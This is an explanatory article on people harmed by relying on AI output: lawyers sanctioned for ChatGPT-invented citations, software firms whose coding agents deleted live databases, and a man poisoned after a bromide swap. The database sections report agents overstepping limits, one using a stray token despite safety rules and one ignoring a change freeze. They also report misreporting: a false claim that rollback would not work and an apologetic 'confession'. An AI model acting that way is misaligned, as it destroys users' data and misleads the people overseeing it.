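# When the AI user is also the victim of its failures

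## What it means for a user to be harmed by their own AI system

A harmed AI user is a person or organisation that relies on an AI system and suffers a loss because the system produced a wrong output or took a wrong action. The loss may be deleted data, an illness, a fine, a suspended licence or a bill for damages. Blame and liability are hard to settle in such cases because the person hurt by the error is often the one who could have caught it by checking. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in a New York federal court in which lawyers filed precedents that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had invented.

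### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year time limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted precedents showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

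Steven Schwartz, who had practised for about thirty years, always in state courts, did the research. As Judge P. Kevin Castel recounts in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), the firm's research subscription gave only limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from the press and family members, and thought it was a sort of super search engine. He first told it to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit, then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings, and more cases. ChatGPT supplied excerpts and summaries of decisions that did not exist, and Schwartz based his argument on them. Because he was not admitted to practise in that court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on March 1. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases.

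Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions. Castel could not find them either, and in April he ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They handed in excerpts on April 25. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023), noticed that several were scanned screenshots with part of the ChatGPT interface showing. Schwartz did not admit that the cases had come from ChatGPT until May 25, after Castel had threatened sanctions.

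Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented cases, was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. In his May *Affidavit* (2023), Schwartz swore that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability" of its content, which suggested that he received the reassurance before he gave the cases to the court. In June he said instead that he had asked only after the judge's order of May 4, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel counted the change in his account as evidence of bad faith.

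On June 22 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each real judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. The same day he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

Schwartz was the user: he asked an AI system for output and relied on it. He was also a deployer, a user who uses an AI system in a profession or business, sometimes in dealing with customers. OpenAI was the provider, the company that develops the system or sells access to it. The European Union's AI Act has its own versions of the deployer and provider categories. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI failures that follows the Act, notes that a person using AI privately is not a deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is only a user, for example.

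A hallucination is invented or unsupported content that an AI system presents as fact. The term covers misrepresented legal authorities as well as invented ones. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a running database of court decisions, Damien Charlotin counts ten fabricated authorities in *Mata* and another seven that the filings misrepresented.

Verification means checking output against an independent source before relying on it, and in *Mata* it would have been easy. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision, and the citation for *Varghese* leads to a different case. The fake decision is also inconsistent. It opens with Susan Varghese's claim over a death, then turns to Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to board. Asking ChatGPT about its own cases did not verify them, because the answer came from the same source as the error. Willison adds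 that ChatGPT had no way to do the double-check described in its reply. Schwartz's belief that the site could not be making cases up is an example of over-reliance, the habit of accepting AI output more readily than its accuracy warrants.

The fine was a sanction, a penalty that a court or professional body imposes for misconduct. Castel needed no new law on AI to impose it, because Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already applied. Under that rule, anyone who presents a document to the court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. The rule binds lawyers and self-represented litigants, people who conduct a case without a lawyer.

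### Three conditions and two kinds of loss

A user counts as harmed by their own AI system if they chose to use it, relied on its output or on an action it took for them, and bore a loss that correct output would have avoided. The definition includes actions because some AI systems, called agents, run commands or change files as well as producing text.

This definition excludes harms that don't come from relying on the system. Allmendinger and colleagues mention a 2024 incident in which Google's Gemini chatbot produced a message telling a student to die. The student was a user, and the message may well have done harm, but that harm would have come from reading the message rather than trusting it.

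The condition about loss is a counterfactual test. It is met if the loss would not have happened without the error, even if the error was not the only cause. An accurate answer would have left Schwartz with no precedents and probably a losing motion, but with nothing to be fined for. Yet Castel wrote that the record would look quite different had the lawyers come clean soon after Avianca's challenge, and much of his finding of bad faith rests on what they did in April and May. ChatGPT's error was necessary for the fine, and the lawyers' own conduct very likely was too.

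The losses come in two kinds. The failure itself causes a direct loss, such as deleted data or illness. An imposed loss is one that a court, regulator, employer or customer places on the user because of the failure, as in *Mata*. Imposed losses exist because an institution is protecting someone other than the user. Castel described the $5,000, which went to the court's registry, as a deterrent rather than punishment or compensation. It was meant to protect people who might face the next fake citation.

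The user in such a case is therefore both victim and wrongdoer, and the two descriptions of *Mata* on record each emphasize one of these roles. *Incident 541* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Schwartz and LoDuca both as deployers of the system and as people it harmed. A machine-made classification in the entry gives the AI as the main cause. Judge Castel held that the lawyers had abandoned their responsibilities. The two descriptions are compatible because the entry records who was harmed, while Castel decided who had broken a duty.

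A court could waive an imposed loss, because that loss depends on a rule, but it can't undo a direct loss and can only make someone else pay for it. Waiving an imposed loss would not help the opponents and judges whose time the fake cases had wasted.

Official definitions of an AI incident fit a user's direct losses better than they fit fines. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights or legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers similar harms but requires them to be more severe. A wiped database could count as harm to property. A fine on the user doesn't clearly fit either list,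 although the event that led to it may qualify because it harmed others.

### What the definition leaves out

Misuse differs because the user intends to harm others. A fraudster who writes scam letters with a chatbot gets the output they wanted. The AI Incident Database lists *Mata* under misinformation and marks the intent as unintentional, and Castel accepted that the lawyers had not acted for financial gain or out of personal animus. The definition also doesn't refer to self-injury in the psychiatric sense, where a person hurts their own body on purpose, since harmed users want the system to work.

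Many victims of AI never chose to use it. Allmendinger and colleagues describe independent Turkish news outlets that lost 60 to 80 per cent of their search traffic after Google changed its algorithms. The outlets had not decided to rely on an AI system and had no output to check, so the question of whether they were careless does not arise.

Medicine has a closer concept, the "second victim". In *Medical error* (2000), Albert Wu recalled a young hospital doctor who missed the signs of a dangerous heart condition on a patient's trace and whose peers promptly judged the doctor incompetent. Wu wrote that patients are the first victims of such errors and the doctors who make them are the second. *An Evidence and Consensus-Based Definition of Second Victim* (Vanhaecht, Seys and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 83 publications and widened the term to any health care worker who suffers after an unanticipated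 adverse event, an unintentional error or an injury to a patient.

A sanctioned lawyer resembles a second victim in that both make a mistake at work, put someone they were meant to serve at risk, and suffer for it themselves. But the concept of a second victim assumes there is also a patient, whereas a harmed user may be the only person hurt. The suffering differs too. *Second victim* (Silva, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 sources on the concept and found that 27 mentioned guilt, while 11 mentioned ethical or legal effects. For users like Schwartz, the legal effect is the main part of the loss. Vanhaecht and colleagues also exclude reckless or malicious staff, while the definition of a harmed user doesn't mention fault. Castel's finding of bad faith might well disqualify Schwartz as a second victim, but he still counts as a harmed user because he lost money over invented cases.

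*Abandon the term “second victim”* (Clarkson, Haskell and colleagues, 2019), written by four patient advocates who each lost a parent or child after medical errors, rejects the medical term altogether. It argues that victims bear no responsibility for what happened to them, so professionals who take the label make preventable harm look like bad luck. A similar objection could be made to calling Schwartz simply a victim of ChatGPT. "Harmed user" is a narrower phrase for a person who lost something by relying on a faulty system, and it leaves open how responsible they were for the loss.

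### Three hard cases

A client whose lawyer used AI is not a harmed user unless the client agreed to its use, because the lawyer chose the tool. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists Mata among those harmed. In a later case, lawyers for the Chicago Housing Authority cited a decision that ChatGPT had made up, and the OECD's *Chicago Housing Authority Lawyers Cite Fake AI-Generated Case in Court Filing* (2025) calls the resulting harm indirect but material. It is also unclear how much Mata lost because of the AI, since Castel held that the bankruptcy could not extend the Convention's time limit, and honest research would probably not have saved the claim.

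Suppose a company orders an employee to use an AI tool and then dismisses them over one of its errors. The company chose to use the tool, and an organisation can be a user, so the company is the harmed user if it also pays damages to a customer. The employee has lost a job over somebody else's decision, and comes close to what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. An employee who was free to decide when to use the tool and had time to check it would be closer to being a harmed user. LoDuca is also hard to classify. According to Schwartz, LoDuca had no idea how the research had been done, so it is hard to say that he chose ChatGPT, but Castel sanctioned him for signing without making any inquiry of his own.

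The case of a user who was warned and went ahead seems the easiest of these at first, but it becomes difficult. Every ChatGPT page at the time carried a footer saying that it might produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Willison thinks nobody reads such notices, including lawyers. Whether users read the warning affects how much blame they deserve, but a user who ignores it has still chosen the system, relied on it and been harmed by it.

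A person who thinks the output is false and uses it anyway is not relying on it. Schwartz testified that he had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but did not make clear whether that was before the March filing. Castel found that by April 25 Schwartz knew of a high probability that two of the cases did not exist and avoided confirming it. Willison had found it surprisingly hard to make ChatGPT expand *Varghese* into a full opinion without obvious warnings appearing, and wondered whether the April documents were a deliberate cover-up. Castel did not go that far. Still, Schwartz seems to have begun as a harmed user and ended up defending material he had good reason to doubt.

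### The other victims

When an AI system harms its user, it usually harms other people too. Castel wrote that fake judicial opinions can hurt the opposing party, which spends money exposing them; the court, which loses time; the client, who may go without genuine arguments; and the judges whose names appear on rulings they never wrote. When an institution imposes the user's loss, others are almost always affected, because the institution is acting on somebody else's behalf. A direct loss can affect only the user, but a company's deleted database may also hold its customers' records.

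It is uncertain how often users are the main victims. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that the people harmed in AI incidents are often third parties, groups or society at large. *AI Harmonics* (2025), however, reports that users and vulnerable groups bear the most harms in its data. Users lead for harms to autonomy, with 29 incidents, while vulnerable groups lead for physical harm, with 22 incidents against 14 for users. These figures classify incidents by victim and type of harm, so they do not show how many users were harmed by trusting a wrong answer.

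Companies seem to see the danger AI poses to themselves more clearly than the danger it poses to others. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had made to American investors. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, which tend to hurt the company directly, but for 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the information people depend on.

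## Fines, suspensions and lost licences in the courts

Courts have left the fullest record of users harmed by an AI system's errors, because judges publish their reasons. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting the decisions in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the collection had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most penalties are small, but a few lawyers have lost the right to practise, usually after lying about the error or repeating it.

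### How many cases there are

Growth was steep until early 2026. In June 2025, eDiscovery Today (2025) reported 149 cases, 39 of which Charlotin had identified in May. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a paper testing whether AI models flag that the right legal authority is missing, cites 2,203 matters in October 2026. Of these, 1,264 date from that year, which leaves about 940 for the previous two and a half years. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, American federal courts alone dealt with 367 cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026.

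The number of cases has since fallen. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. Some of the fall will disappear as late entries come in. In late January 2026 the database held 912 cases, at least 50 of them from that month, so Charlotin must have found roughly 80 of the older decisions afterwards. But the fourth quarter is running at about half the pace of the third, a drop that late entries alone don't seem to explain.

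Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Demir is less hopeful and cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently decline. The test included GPT-5.1, but newer models have since replaced it, so the test doesn't rule out a more recent improvement. Another possibility is that the errors are getting harder to see. In 933 of Demir's 2,203 matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. A judge can expose a nonexistent case with one search, but has to read a real one to find out that a lawyer has misused it.

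Charlotin's database includes a decision if the judge found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions for unconfirmed allegations. It therefore misses fakes that nobody noticed, fakes that a user caught before filing, and fakes in disputes that settled without a ruling. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. There is also no count of filings that used AI without trouble, so the total can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

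Some entries may not involve AI at all. Among the 50 newest decisions in the January version, 44 list the AI tool only as "implied". Such inferences can go beyond the evidence. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal. The lawyer could not explain them but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The judges referred her to their disciplinary counsel without settling where the citations had come from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a separate tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed the case as a documented AI incident.

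British counts depend heavily on the definition used. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched the year's published judgments for England and Wales and found at least 25 with undisclosed AI use or other problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). One of the 25 concerns a police officer who asked Microsoft's Copilot for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. The officer was taken off frontline duty for using the tool that way at all, not for trusting a wrong answer.

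### Which lawyers judges catch

Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. An updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of American public defenders, gives a total of 1,345 for April 2026, including 803 self-represented litigants, 509 lawyers and 16 judges. The judges are few, but their errors are a particular problem for the parties, who cannot prevent them by checking their own papers.

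Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms in 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. Of 129 firms and government offices, 65 were solo practices and 51 had between 2 and 25 lawyers, together making up 90 per cent of the total. Only two firms had more than a thousand lawyers. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56 per cent of the cases and from the defendant's in 31 per cent.

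Only 34 of the cases identified the AI tool, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. Six involved AI tools from Westlaw and three involved tools from LexisNexis. Lawyers buy these tools specifically for legal research. Demir cites an evaluation in which such commercial tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries. The queries date from 2024 and the tools have probably improved, but a lawyer who paid for a specialist product around that time could still face a disciplinary panel.

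Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so part of the 90 per cent figure reflects how common those practices are. It is hard to say how much more often small firms make these mistakes without knowing their share of court filings. Heavy caseloads and too little support, both of which Pfefferkorn mentions, could plausibly make them more prone to error, as could limited access to legal databases. One lawyer told Cheong and colleagues that a Westlaw subscription was unaffordable, which left only the free database that came with bar membership. Schwartz had a similar problem in *Mata*.

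Only five lawyers appear in more than one of the 114 cases. One of them, the family lawyer William Panichi, appears in four cases from a single 30-day period.

### What the penalties look like

Heather Hersh, a Dallas lawyer, received one of the lighter fines. Her firm was appealing against an order to pay its opponents' legal fees after a badly researched lawsuit. As Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Hersh's reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. When the judges of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked her to explain, she said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges did not believe this and sent her more questions. She then named several legal databases and admitted using AI, though only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs.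 The judges checked the case summaries in three of the databases and found none of the quotations.

On 18 February 2026 the court fined Hersh $2,500. Legal Newsline reported that she might have avoided the fine by admitting what she had done. Her firm had by then won its appeal despite the fake material.

The bill in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case decided on 30 March 2026, was more than forty times as large, at about $110,000. According to UIC Law Library, the plaintiffs asked for judgment without a trial in papers that contained what looked like hallucinated authorities, which the defendants flagged repeatedly. The judge also found a false word-count certificate and improperly filed exhibits. The judge ordered the plaintiffs and their out-of-state lawyer to pay $15,500, and the lawyer to pay more than $80,000 of the defendants' legal fees as well. A local lawyer, who was supposed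 to help keep the case within the court's rules, owed more than $14,000 for failing to take a meaningful part. The judge also dismissed the clients' claims for good.

Most of that sum compensated the other side. The same is true of *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, where an Alabama lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 in opponents' fees. Much of the gap between fines like Hersh's and bills like *Couvrette*'s therefore reflects how much work the fakes made for other people and whether the judge made the lawyer pay for it.

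The penalties for Mike Sethi and William Rounds, two Californian immigration lawyers, went beyond money. Their opening brief for a family seeking asylum cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed two quotations to real opinions that don't contain them. The government's lawyers flagged none of this. Rounds found the fake cases while preparing for the hearing, and Sethi then asked the court to correct what he called typographical errors. He offered two real cases with similar names, but neither supported the points he had made. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded a few minutes later that it was possible. An unlicensed law graduate had written the brief, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases in it.

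On 3 June 2026, in *LNU v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It also required them to send the order to the client, opponent and judge in each of their pending cases. The asylum seekers in *LNU* had already won their petition.

The two men said that their firm prohibited AI and that the brief writers had probably used it without permission. If so, neither man chose the system, and they fit the definition of a harmed user no better than LoDuca. The judges considered the prohibition irrelevant. They explained in the order that the violation occurs when a lawyer signs and files the document, and that it generally does not matter whether a fake case came from an AI tool or the lawyer's own head.

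In July the Board of Immigration Appeals, a tribunal within the Justice Department, also suspended Sethi, with immediate effect, based on the Ninth Circuit's order. He asked it to reconsider. He disputed the finding of deliberate dishonesty and argued that disclosure requirements would protect the public well enough, that he had reformed his practice, and that his clients would suffer. Mullane (2026), in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney*, rejected these arguments and called the claims about clients speculative. Under the Board's regulations, a person under any order restricting their practice doesn't count as an attorney, and the Board presumes that its own discipline should follow a federal court's. It suspended Sethi from practice before the immigration courts, the Board and the Department of Homeland Security for six months, counting from the same day in June. This suspension probably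 hurt him more than the Ninth Circuit's, because his firm mainly handles immigration work.

A licensing body can stop a lawyer from practising altogether, while a court can only exclude a lawyer from its own cases. On 16 July 2026, Ontario's Law Society Tribunal suspended the Toronto lawyer Jisuh Lee for six months and ordered her to pay $10,000. Mach (2026), in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license*, reports that this may be the first Canadian suspension to rest partly on AI use. In an estate dispute, Lee had filed a written argument that cited only nonexistent or irrelevant authorities, and then told the court that she had not used ChatGPT. She later admitted that she had lied, and put it down to fear of the consequences and "sheer embarrassment". A judge had already referred her for criminal contempt proceedings.

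Abishek Kumar, who was on the British register of foreign lawyers, faced discipline over a 2024 conviction for knowingly employing someone who had no right to work in the country. As Dino (2026) describes in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*, Kumar answered the charges with misleading quotations and citations from an AI system. The regulator spotted them and pointed him to a High Court ruling on this problem. Kumar admitted using AI and sent a second set of citations, which were little more useful. He had also used AI to draft an email explaining the first mistakes, and the email contained new ones. In a decision reported in September 2026, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck him off the register. It considered that either the conviction or the false citations would have justified this on its own.

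Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes how Cleveland attorney Arleesha Wilson cited four cases that did not exist while representing a security company in a lawsuit against the city. The judge told her to produce copies or explain why she couldn't. She filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases. At a contempt hearing, she at first refused to admit that they were fake and offered three others. She did not confirm that she had used AI until the judge asked directly. The judge fined her $7,500 in October 2025, and she had paid none of it by March 2026.

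On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended Wilson indefinitely. The fake cases were a small part of the reasons, and she would quite possibly have lost her licence even if she had never used a chatbot. The complaint against her covered five client matters, and a couple whose roofing dispute she had neglected had won $625,000 from her for malpractice.

### The error or the lie

All three licensing bodies acted on more than a single honest mistake. Lee lied, Kumar repeated the error after a warning, and Wilson stalled for months in addition to her other misconduct. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit judges wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised in their first correction, and that the gravity of the discipline "is owed to this repeated failure of candor".

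Of the 50 newest decisions in the January 2026 version of Charlotin's database, 21 involved lawyers other than prosecutors, none of whom lost a licence. Five received warnings, and one of those five was also ordered to hire local counsel. Two faced referral to the bar, and one lost permission to appear in that case. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer had taken a nonexistent case from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service. The judge called the error inadvertent and imposed no penalty.

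*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases in which a court had reached a final outcome for or against a lawyer. The outcome depended first on the gravity of the original error, and nearly every highly material error led to a serious consequence. Serious consequences were substantially more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, shifted blame or made further errors after someone had alerted them, and markedly less common when they admitted the problem promptly. This is an association, and lawyers who admitted the problem promptly may also have made smaller mistakes or differed in other ways. Feldman counts more than suspensions as serious consequences, so the findings apply to penalties in general rather than to the loss of licences specifically.

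Honesty has not always helped much. Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico defence lawyer, filed a criminal appeal brief in which ChatGPT had made up testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In his written response and at the hearing, he acknowledged using ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that he also admitted checking nothing and not telling his client. The judges held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board. The fine was twice what Hersh paid for being evasive, though invented witnesses in a criminal case are arguably far worse than invented quotations in a fee dispute.

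A closer comparison with Hersh is Amarsingh, a lawyer whom another federal appeals court sanctioned nine days earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that ChatGPT fabricated seven citations in her brief and that she admitted using it when the judges asked. She paid $1,000, less than Hersh, but the judges still referred her for discipline. Her lack of intent to mislead did not protect her because the judges applied an objective standard to her conduct.

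*Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case, is the strongest evidence against the claim that lawyers lose their right to practise for lying rather than for filing false citations. In this fee dispute between a lawyer and a city, both sides' papers cited authorities that AI had made up. On 8 June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. The law firm Steptoe reports that she also barred the two out-of-state lawyers from every case in the district for two years, and traced the false citations to their "practice of blindly relying on technology". That ban is four times as long as the one Sethi and Rounds received after repeated false statements. UIC Law Library also links a three-month suspension from a federal district in Alabama, in *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, to the false statements of law themselves.

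So judges do sometimes bar lawyers from their courts for the error alone. The claim is better supported for licences, though by only a handful of decisions, and it has to cover repeated errors as well as dishonesty, because nobody accused Kumar of being dishonest. The Ontario tribunal had also published no reasons when it suspended Lee. Tom Macintosh Zheng, a lawyer who commented on the case to Mach, warned against concluding that misusing AI earns a six-month suspension, since the lie may have strongly influenced the penalty. Discipline is also slow, and in Wilson's case about a year and a half passed between the brief and the suspension. Some of the lawyers whom judges referred in 2026 may therefore yet lose their licences for a first mistake they admitted at once.

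Using AI is not an offence in any of these American appeals courts, as the Ninth Circuit explained, so a lawyer who lies about using it is hiding something permitted. The lawyer's mistake was filing authorities without reading them, which is obvious from the brief whatever tool produced it. The judges concluded that there is "no upside" to denying AI use. A fine follows fairly directly from the AI system's error and the lawyer's failure to check it. A suspension usually also results from something the lawyer did weeks or months later, when the AI system was no longer involved.

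### Litigants without a lawyer

A self-represented litigant has no licence to lose, but may have the whole case at stake. The first such ruling came on 14 June 2023, eight days before Castel's order in *Mata*. The judge found several fake citations in the papers of a plaintiff who was suing the Federal National Mortgage Association without a lawyer, and suspected that AI had generated them. The American cases Pfefferkorn downloaded included 160 with self-represented litigants and 114 with lawyers. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that people without lawyers often turn to AI because they can't get one.

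Judges gave only a warning to 16 of the 28 self-represented litigants in the 50 January decisions. Charlotin records no outcome for another five. Three had to pay. A Californian owed $500, an Israeli in a small claims court owed 3,000 shekels, and a litigant in Washington faced an order for costs. Elrod mentions another litigant, in Mississippi, who had to reimburse Amazon for the cost of responding to fabricated citations.

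These users lose more than the fines. One judge struck a couple's filings from the record, and a Texas court received a recommendation to permanently dismiss a woman's claim against a health company. Others had their arguments ignored. A person who asks a chatbot for help and gets six invented precedents also loses the chance to make whatever real argument there was. Many of these claims may have been weak to begin with, and it is rarely possible to tell whether a filing without invented precedents would have done better.

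Whether they could have checked depends on the kind of error. Free Law Project, the non-profit organisation where Hicks works, offers free tools for comparing AI output with real court records, so anyone who knows about them can find out whether a case exists. Checking whether a real case supports the point requires the ability to read case law. The Ninth Circuit judges compared the common mistakes of the newest legal AI tools, such as mistaking an argument the court rejected for its ruling, to those of a first-semester law student. A litigant without legal training is unlikely to notice them. If misread cases are replacing invented ones, the users least able to check will face the errors that are hardest to catch.

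### Opponents who miss the fakes

Lawyers can lose money over an opponent's use of AI. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California Court of Appeal held in 2025 that no court paper should contain a citation that the lawyer responsible has not "personally read and verified". The court also declined to award the opposing lawyers their fees, because they had not reported the fake citations to it. They bore part of the cost of the AI system's error for failing to check their opponent's document, though they were not harmed users, since someone else had chosen the system and relied on it. By contrast, the defendants in *Couvrette*, who repeatedly flagged the suspect authorities, recovered more than $94,000.

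## Deleted data, damages, lost jobs and illness

Outside the courts, AI errors have caused users to lose data, money and jobs and, in one published case, to become ill. Nobody seems to collect these losses as thoroughly as Charlotin collects court decisions, so the evidence consists of individual cases, some publicised by the victims themselves. The most detailed case is that of PocketOS, a small software company whose coding agent deleted its live database in April 2026.

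### Two deleted databases

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Its coding agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test version separate from the one customers use. Founder Jer Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the company's host, Railway. To authorise the command, it used an API token, a digital key that lets one program control another, which it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and its backups.

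The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The firms, which were PocketOS's customers, shared this direct loss although they had not chosen the agent.

Railway was neither the user nor the provider of the AI system, yet the most obvious missing safeguard was its own. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but a deletion made through the API, the channel that programs use, took effect immediately. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Abdelwahab, explains that scripts had always relied on the API to carry out requests as given. This was a known feature. In a support thread called *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee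 told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

The token was the other weak point. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and says nothing warned him it could also delete volumes. He complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process didn't make clear which to pick and that the easiest route gave the token too much access.

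Cursor advertised guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems, and Crane had added safety rules to the project. Neither stopped the agent from deleting the volume. One rule that the agent later quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule's intent covered the deletion but its wording did not. Such rules are also just text that the model reads before it acts, and Crane now argues that the real barrier has to be in the systems that receive the command.

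When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced what he calls a confession, including a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and may apologize to please the user. The guess is a plausible explanation, but the confession is weak evidence for it. Crane deferred to a later post the question of how much responsibility belongs to the model. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

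Crane also made mistakes. He had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and he had no recent backup outside Railway, whose documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many people on X blamed him for trusting an agent with critical work. His own post lists earlier cases of Cursor agents ignoring instructions, including one in which a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", so the danger was public before April, though he may have looked these cases up only afterwards. In his defence, he had paid for a leading model, set explicit rules and given the agent a task in a test environment, and he told ABC News, "I thought we were protected".

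Railway recovered the data from off-site disaster backups about two days after the deletion. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and the attention probably helped, given what Railway had told the customer of 13 April. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. PocketOS apparently lost no data, but it did lose two days and a great deal of work.

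Nine months earlier, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had a similar experience with Replit, a service whose agent builds software from plain-language descriptions. He was trying it out and had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune reported in July 2025 that the agent ran commands anyway and wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. No safeguard separated the development database from the live one.

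The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He recovered the data by hand anyway, but had he believed the agent, he could have lost it permanently. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim in future. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of the two kinds of database, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

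### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known medical case. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and, having studied nutrition in college, decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide that he bought online, and ate it for three months.

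Too much bromide can cause psychosis. Within a day of admission, the man was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He recovered during a three-week stay and was still stable without antipsychotic medication two weeks after leaving.

This was a direct loss, but ChatGPT's part in it is uncertain. The doctors never saw the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Their patient had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* says more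 definitely that the chatbot suggested the swap.

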